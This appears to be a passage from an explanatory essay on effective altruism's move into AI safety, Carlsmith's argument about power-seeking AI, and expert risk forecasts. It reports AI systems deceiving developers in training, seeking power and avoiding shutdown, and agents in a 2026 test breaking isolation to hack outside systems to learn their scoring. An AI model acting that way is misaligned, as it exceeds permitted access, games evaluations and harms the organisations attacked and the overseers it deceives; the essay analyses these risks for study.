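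The charity answered the question of whether its values had changed with "No — not at all". That's believable. If the best opportunities really are in AI, a charity that wants to do the most good should concentrate there, just as GiveWell concentrates on global health. But the decision has a drawback even if the values stay the same. The charity reached its view about AI by comparing causes, and it has now largely stopped doing the research that could overturn that view. Its announcement gives two examples of news that might change its course, one about where AI is heading and the other about how well its strategy is working, but neither involves finding a better cause. Other organisations can look for one, but they don't have the same audience of people choosing careers.

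### Student groups, Anthropic and governments

Some university EA groups have also taken neutral names or become AI safety groups, which can teach the subject without mentioning effective altruism. Most of the experts Justen and colleagues surveyed wanted separate EA and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities, but they were unsure about the top 100. 34th Street Magazine reported that by 2024 everyone who had run the University of Pennsylvania's EA club had graduated or left "to do AI safety." A student named Hazem Hassan revived the club and was soon considering a career in AI safety.

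A group that openly recruits for AI safety at least avoids the dishonesty that worried Zabel. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, found EA interesting but quit because she disliked "how instrumental I felt" while steering students towards particular careers.

Still, a programme can stop using the effective altruism name while continuing to take money from the movement's donors. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants for a summer camp in California, with scholarships of up to $50,000. The fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, aimed partly to expose them to EA ideas. One student, Evan Osgood, heard alignment researchers describe their work and became convinced that the problem was serious. He now studies prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text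 a language model reads. His research would make sense to any security engineer, but EA donors paid for his introduction to the field.

Anthropic is a good example of how little can be learned from a label. Daniela Amodei, its president, has said that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and has compared her position to sharing some of an ideology's views without belonging to a party. Her position is coherent, but it is also convenient for a company whose critics use the term as an insult, so her statement is weak evidence of what she believes. The company's personal ties to the movement remain close. Fortune (2025) reported that her husband, Karnofsky, had joined the company that January to help with its safety strategy, and that Anthropic hadn't announced it.

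AI safety work in government is more clearly separate from effective altruism, because governments pay their own staff. In the discussion of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one commenter guessed that Britain's AI taskforce and related groups alone had hired a hundred people. He thought this made it very hard to claim that AI safety would stay neglected. A hundred people would have been a large addition to a field that had about 400 full-time workers in 2022.

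### Who still identifies with the movement

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many AI safety workers consider themselves effective altruists. The 2023 survey gives some evidence of their attitudes. Justen and colleagues wrote to 54 experts whom staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism already knew, and 19 replied. A majority said that engaging with EA generally improves people's safety work, for instance by helping them set priorities. Some also blamed it for an association with cults and for sending promising researchers into abstract or unproductive projects. Justen and colleagues warned that they were less likely to know experts with a low opinion of EA's influence.

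Among those who replied, experts who worked on governance agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that the field should include many more people who are "not into EA". Perhaps the EA label was more of a drawback for them because they dealt with officials, but with so few replies the difference could be due to chance.

Even a proper count would be hard to interpret. A commenter on Barnes's post had met many supposed "EA" AI safety people who had no particular interest in comparing causes or extending moral concern to more beings, and were just worried about a danger they thought was near. Some of them might identify as effective altruists in a survey because their friends and funders do, while other people who hold the movement's values might not because of FTX.

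### A government evaluator

A chemist at a government institute that tests AI models might study whether a new model would help an amateur make a nerve agent. She is plainly doing AI safety, but it would be odd to call her an effective altruist if she has never read an EA text, taxpayers pay her salary, and she wants to prevent a poisoning in her own country.

But EA donors helped build the field she works in. Some of her colleagues may have trained on EA grants, and she may use tests that EA grantees designed. If the donors stopped giving, she would keep her job but might have fewer outside researchers to learn from. She is a bit like a nurse who relies on GiveWell's money for the bednets she hands out but doesn't need the donors' philosophy to understand why children should sleep under them.

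A critic could answer that the movement influences the chemist in a way it doesn't influence the nurse. If people funded by EA donors designed the tests, they may have chosen chemical weapons and left out, say, biased loan decisions, and she would have adopted their priorities without knowing it. This is a fair concern about any such institute, and one can check it by asking who chose the tests and what they omitted. The concern affects whether she is testing for the right things, but it doesn't make her results wrong. If the model gives an amateur a working recipe for a nerve agent, her government has a problem regardless of who designed the test.

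## The argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic

The best-known argument for AI safety is that very capable AI could end up with aims nobody intended, gain power to pursue them, and become impossible for people to stop. A government chemist who checks whether an AI model can write a nerve-agent recipe has a different worry, which is what people might do with the model.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split this argument into six premises and gave each one a probability. He estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which is lower than talk of apocalypse might suggest. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, which already funded the cause.

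### Intelligence, goals and power

The argument rests on two ideas. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom called the "orthogonality thesis". Carlsmith's example is a program built to lose at chess. If its designers made it more intelligent, it would get better at losing. It wouldn't start trying to win or to relieve poverty, even after it learned what people mean by "good".

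So we can't count on a very intelligent system to be kind just because it is intelligent. But Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible in principle, and it doesn't show that anything will go wrong. High intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems people actually build, not least because the builders want them to.

The other idea is that most goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which people in the field call "instrumental convergence". Imagine a system that has no hostility toward people and whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. More computers would let it calculate more digits, money would buy more computers, and being switched off would end the calculation. A system with the goal of curing a disease would have much the same reasons to acquire computers and money and to stay switched on.

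The psychologist Steven Pinker has ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* rightly replied that he had missed the argument, since the pi system could have reason to seek power without any such lust. A better objection is that the argument depends heavily on the system's goal. A program trying to lose one game of chess has little use for money, and being switched off afterwards would not affect its goal. Instrumental convergence matters most for open-ended goals that reach far into the future, and even then a system has reason to seize power only if the attempt is likely to succeed.

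Some people argue more simply that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, and that our fate would likewise depend on smarter machines. Carlsmith found this suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people can shape the systems they build.

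### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. A superintelligence would probably have all three, but a system could have them without being far better than humans at nearly everything.

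Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
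| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

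He did not trust the number much. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that he talked about the subject most with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Even so, the multiplication helps show which disagreements matter. If it were certain that people could build these systems and would have strong reasons to do so, the total would rise only to 9.9%, with Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged. Someone can therefore accept very bold forecasts of AI progress and still think the danger fairly small. If that person also put 80% on each of premises 3, 4 and 5, the total would be about 49%. Most of the difference between mild and severe worry comes from views about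 alignment and about how well people would respond when it failed.

The premises aren't independent, though. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the difficulty of alignment allowed for the progress researchers might make in 50 years. If the systems arrive in 10 years, researchers will have much less time, and 40% may be too low.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considered such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and gave his arguments in writing. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

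In one argument, Pinker objects to the first premise, or at least to a common way of defending it. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull humans to smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

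Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires no more sophisticated definition. He compared Pinker's position to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though anyone can see without a theory of size that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had argued over whether larger models would stop making simple mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected they would, and by his account Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In his September letter, Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported.

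For more systematic evidence, Alexander cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He also cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rather like an IQ score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's newer model a score of 167.

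Alexander seems right about the trend. Models that are better at translation tend to be better at programming and forecasting too, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop just below human level. But a shared factor shows only that abilities rise together over the range the tests cover. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticizes people who rank models as preschoolers, high-schoolers and so on. They assume the stages are distances along a single line, but the stages may be a series of different changes that children happen to go through in order.

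Pinker's point about experiments also holds. Even if a machine designed a new drug in an hour, people would still have to test it and wait to see whether patients recovered. This could slow a powerful system down a great deal. It is a weaker objection to the first premise, which requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some important tasks. Carlsmith agreed that intelligence has many dimensions, but noted that the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

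In November, Pinker (2026) continued the exchange with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer reply. Robbins (2026) noted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both men agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. But Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he didn't feel they had made progress so far.

### Why anyone would build a dangerous system

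Most of Carlsmith's doubt about the second premise came from the possibility that collections of specialised programs would do the work instead of systems that plan, much as Karnofsky had once hoped that advanced AI would consist of tools. That was a reasonable hope in 2021, but it looks much weaker now that companies sell agents widely. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes programmers who mostly supervise AI agents, which can create more agents to help them.

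People can have a strong incentive to build such systems even if nobody wants a dangerous one. Carlsmith compared the situation to a market for tables. If people will buy tables and a carpenter can make only flammable ones, the carpenter has an incentive to make those, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof table.

The third premise depends on AI being like the flammable tables, which Carlsmith thought less likely than not. Developers only have to make sure that a system doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually meet, not that its goals are perfect. They can limit what it can do, monitor it, and train it against any power-seeking they observe, which he thought might help a lot. Ordinary testing should also expose many faulty systems before release, and a company that released one anyway could face lawsuits, regulation and angry customers.

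Training rewards behaviour, and two systems can behave alike in training while having different aims. A system that aimed to gain power later would have a reason to be helpful now, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or refuse to release it. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a machine waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, helps to end poverty and cure most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone. Pinker opened his November essay with the killing in this scenario, as an example of doomsday forecasting. The scenario shows why good behaviour in tests could be less reassuring than it looks, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

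Carlsmith did not assume that such deception would be common. The system would have to care about what happened after its release, expect to gain enough from the deception, and avoid getting caught by people looking for it. He also gave weight to more familiar failures. A company might misjudge its own product, or release a system it knew was doubtful because a rival was about to do the same.

### Warnings before a large disaster

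The fourth premise sets a high threshold of $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith compares to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected many smaller failures before anything so large, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond to them. This is probably the best objection to the premise, and it was one of his reasons for giving the premise a 35% chance of being false.

There are many AI developers, and some are less careful than others. If a safe method makes a system slower or more expensive, a cautious company that adopts it will be at a disadvantage against a reckless one. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination because of its record on climate change. Power-seeking failures would also be harder to clean up than most accidents. Radioactive contamination can spread for a long time, but a power-seeking AI would also work against the people trying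 to contain it.

Some of the smaller failures have now happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test communicated with one another and hacked Hugging Face as well as some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

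The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agents broke into another company's systems as a means to a mundane goal. The attack also weakens the hope that testing will catch problems safely, since the harm began in the test itself and an outsider had to raise the alarm. The Anthropic cases are evidence about human error at least as much as about AI, because someone had set up the evaluations wrongly.

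Neither case comes close to satisfying the fourth premise. The damage was far below $1 trillion, and the agents were being tested, whereas the premise is about systems in ordinary use. Agents in a hacking test were also more likely to hack something than an agent that answers customers' emails. An interest in how a test is scored is very different from a plan to control people, and it doesn't show that these agents had lasting goals or would have fought to stay switched on. We also can't tell from the incidents whether a more capable system would do the same thing on a larger scale or could keep control against serious resistance.

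The aftermath gives some support to Carlsmith's hope about warnings. That autumn, OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. One company's restraint is encouraging, but the premise depends on how the least careful developers behave.

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford, was unmoved. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" made popular by science fiction, and likened it to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. He is right that a break-in at a software company is not a step on any known path to extinction. But the comparison with aliens is poor, because nobody has ever had an alien to examine, and people can now study why several hundred agents attacked a company they should not have attacked.

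### Whether a failure could become permanent

A trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the permanent loss of human control. People could switch systems off, pass laws, or use other AI to defend themselves. How much time they would have depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Some older arguments about that speed relied on a feedback loop. Harris explains in *Summary* that an AI system that improved itself would be better equipped to do so again, and after many rounds it might be much smarter than the average human.

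The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this would happen quickly. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". A made-up example shows how much those assumptions matter. If each round of self-improvement makes a system 50% more capable, after ten rounds it is about 58 times as capable as it was at the start. If each percentage gain is instead half the last (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), the system never reaches 2.4 times its original ability, however many rounds it goes through. Both systems improve themselves in every round, so we can't tell which outcome to expect just from knowing that a system can improve itself.

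Recent progress doesn't settle this either. AI agents now do a lot of programming, which may well include work on their successors, so the self-improvement loop is less hypothetical than when Thorstad's paper came out. But Alexander himself attributes the growth in ability mainly to larger models and more training data. That steady growth depends on companies buying more computers, so it doesn't show that a system could take off by itself.

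Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a take-off. If capabilities grow slowly and nobody finds an affordable way to make advanced systems safe, people might watch the systems' failures get worse for years without being able to stop them. A system with long-term aims could also behave well for a long time after release and seek power only when other failures had weakened society.

According to Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad has complained that people keep retreating to weaker versions of the idea when challenged. Retreating to a weaker claim is fine if it is enough for the conclusion. But slower growth gives people more chances to correct their mistakes, so anyone who gives up the claim of explosive growth should usually also lower their probability for the fifth premise.

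The last premise is that losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith left a 5% chance that it is false. AI systems might be conscious and happy, or partly share our values, and might build a good future without us. The program that loses at chess is a reason to doubt that all sufficiently intelligent beings would arrive at the same correct values, as some people expect. Carlsmith thought that sharing power with AI might even turn out to be right, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them by machines they had failed to control. Longtermism deals with how much worse the loss becomes once future generations count.

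Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI could help people develop vaccines or deal with asteroids and climate change, so slowing it down might lead to more deaths. This is a serious argument against a permanent ban, but it does little to rebut the premises, because a system that could design a universal vaccine might still be one nobody knows how to control.

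### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident than Carlsmith. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and wrote of the claim, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." The "it" is superintelligence, which people could still decide not to build. Alexander, whom Pinker treats as a leading doomer, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Worried people's estimates therefore differ several-fold, and those at the lower end think we will probably be fine.

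Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, replied that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. Pinker had similarly accused people in the field of adding one dubious assumption to another, in a passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Carlsmith's table shows how demanding certainty would be. Even if we grant that the systems will exist and that people will want them, the remaining four premises would need to average almost 99% each for a total of 95%.

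Soares has a good answer to this. He argues that perhaps we should multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, rather than those of the steps needed for disaster. Suppose that survival requires researchers to solve alignment, every leading developer to use the solution, and governments to stop anyone who refuses. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 51%. Moderate uncertainty about each step, which made disaster look unlikely in Carlsmith's table, now makes it look about as likely as not. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also suggests that Carlsmith's framing may have pushed readers towards low numbers. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to him very high.

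Carlsmith accepted that splitting an argument into many steps can mislead people, but he thought that refusing to split it could hide how many things have to go wrong. He checked his estimate by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak check, as he more or less admitted, because he was already used to his original six numbers.

Whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe or of the steps to survival depends on what ordinary training tends to produce. If it tends to produce systems that accept correction, a catastrophe requires a long series of failures, and Carlsmith's table is a sensible way to estimate the risk. If it tends to produce systems with unintended goals that they have reason to hide, survival requires a long series of successes. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that superintelligence would be like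 the second case. The break-ins of 2026 make that somewhat easier to believe, but they involved systems that people could still catch and switch off, and nobody has yet been able to test the claim on a system beyond that kind of control.

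## The objection that the risk is too speculative to act on

Many critics think the danger from superintelligence is too speculative to justify laws or large grants. They may mean that nothing like it has ever happened, that it is very improbable, or that nobody can give it a meaningful probability. These are different complaints, and the first doesn't imply the second. In the mid-1960s no surgeon had transplanted a heart from one person to another, but the first transplant was quite likely because several teams were close to trying.

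### Nothing like it has happened

A commenter on the EA Forum post of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) listed things that have never happened, such as a technology that can kill more than a million people and is also cheap and easy to copy, or a supply chain that runs entirely without people. A sceptic can point to this record, whereas a worried person has to explain why the future will be different, usually with a long argument. Another commenter replied that long arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong.

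That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but we can't work out from the record how low it should be. In 1944 no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, and that didn't help anyone predict what happened in 1945. People also disagree about which precedents count. In that study, both sides started from facts about the past that weren't about machines. The worried experts pointed out that many of a continent's large mammals died out when humans arrived, while the sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly.

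Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Nobody could check a prediction of extinction in time for the answer to be useful, but people can check some of the claims that lead up to it, such as whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers or avoid being switched off. If much more capable systems never do either, people who worry about extinction should worry less.

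### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people in another universe. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance he is telling the truth. The expected value of paying him is 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 lives. The same $10 spent on bednets, at about $5,500 per life, would save about 0.002 of a life. So if you maximize expected value, you should pay the stranger. If you lower your estimate to one in a quadrillion, he can promise to save 10¹⁸ people, and the expected value is again 1,000 lives.

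Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Nearly everyone would keep the $10, though philosophers disagree about why that is the right choice.

A risk of several per cent is very different from this. At 5%, the expected loss from human extinction is 400 million lives, so the case for caution doesn't need a magical payoff. Few people would board a plane with a one-in-20 chance of crashing, although only a few hundred lives would be at stake. Even a 0.1% risk is a billion times higher than the chance that the stranger's story is true. Someone who calls AI safety a Pascal's mugging therefore has to show, with an argument about AI, that the probability is minute. The label fits better when supporters of AI safety concede that the probability is minute and then multiply it by astronomical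 numbers of future people.

It may also fit a single donor. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would reduce the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. A donation of $1,000 is a millionth of that, so it reduces the risk by about one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 expected lives saved, compared with 0.18 for bednets. The donation to AI safety therefore saves about 44 times as many lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly change nothing.

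Voters are in a similar position, since one vote almost never decides a national election. But we know that voters together decide it and how their votes produce the result, whereas the donor's figure of 0.1 percentage points was a guess. If the true figure is more than 44 times smaller, the bednets do more good, and if the safety work speeds up the race to build AI, the donation does harm. A donor who distrusts the guess can reasonably give elsewhere. A government or foundation that controls the whole $1 billion doesn't have the same excuse, because on the same guess it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the catastrophe.

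### Whether the probabilities mean anything

These calculations assume that figures such as 5% are meaningful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, called such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that governments should ignore these estimates.

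They compared AI with risks that people can estimate. A car insurer looks at how often similar drivers have crashed, but there are no similar cases for AI. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit and how much damage they do. There is no such theory for AI, so a forecast rests on the forecaster's own judgement, which we might still trust if the forecaster had a good record.

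Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record wouldn't show that her estimates of very small risks are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 10,000 times more likely than it is. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only 1% of her forecasts and barely changes her average score. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores that she is the worse forecaster using the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common scoring method.

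These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. That is still far more than anyone answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty for putting 0% on an event that then happens, but only a very small one for putting 1% on an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there may be reasons for underestimates too, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI development, since a government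 shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

This is a strong argument against banning a technology on the basis of a 10% survey estimate, but a much weaker one for doing nothing, and they don't use it that way. They want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

The main problem with this objection is that refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the decision. Katja Grace, who runs a series of surveys of AI researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions are already big bets on guesses about the future. If a minister refuses to require safety tests that would cost companies $1 billion because nobody knows the risk, she has acted as if the tests were worth less than that. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that their claim that restrictions on AI are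 "likely to increase x-risk" is also a judgement about the probability of extinction, and that they have no better reference class for it than anyone else.

Another option is to report how uncertain an estimate is along with the estimate itself. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. If you know that one face has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A range like this conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure, but a minister would still have to decide how to act on it.

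Risk estimates also depend on what the forecaster assumes people will do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with him about the technology might say 5% because they expected governments to step in. A government would be wrong to treat that 5% as a reason not to act.

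### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the term doesn't mean that AI will be unimportant. Narayanan's slides on the essay give the example of companies turning language models into code editors, which some people then used to make simple apps. Each step gives society time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments try to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient to whichever failures occur.

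*AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right. The Hugging Face attack is a better objection. It happened before any customer had adopted the agents, so slow adoption offered no protection. But Hugging Face noticed the attack and raised the alarm, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

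### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The best-known estimates come from a forecasting tournament, a follow-up study and a series of surveys. Most of them are now several years old.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
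| Sceptics in the follow-up study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts in the follow-up study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power, at any time | 10% |

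The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 89 experts on various dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. They had months to discuss their forecasts and a financial reward for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

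In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, found through Open Philanthropy (which paid for the study) and the wider effective altruism community. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how opinion is divided in general. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert 31. The sceptics' median risk estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%.

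Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried experts gave 88%. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics also thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, gave Scripps News a reason to think so, comparing making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse.

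The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So these sceptics didn't dismiss the danger, and some found their own forecasts worryingly high.

The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the two groups' views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. The Hugging Face attack is a demonstration of a sort, though not of an AI avoiding shutdown.

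AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those it contacted. Critics suspected that worried people were more likely to answer. Grace replied that the invitation hadn't mentioned risk, and that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion of bias, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question, so the median is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

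AI Impacts carried out the newest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, about 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. The median risk estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was about 18%. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the 56-year difference suggests that the wording affects the answers a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as support for their view. Still, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, which they could support without agreeing on how large the risk is.

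Estimates of the risk still differed widely in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Both know the technology well, but people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to work in safety and to speak to reporters about it.

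Risk estimates can also spread by repetition. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers clustered around 10%, while human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were probably trained on the published surveys, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

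Some surveys cover much smaller disasters than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic, a threshold lower than the damage from Hurricane Katrina by Carlsmith's comparison, so these results are not forecasts of extinction.

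### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. By September 2026, AI systems were answering mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

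The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts were further off on this than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

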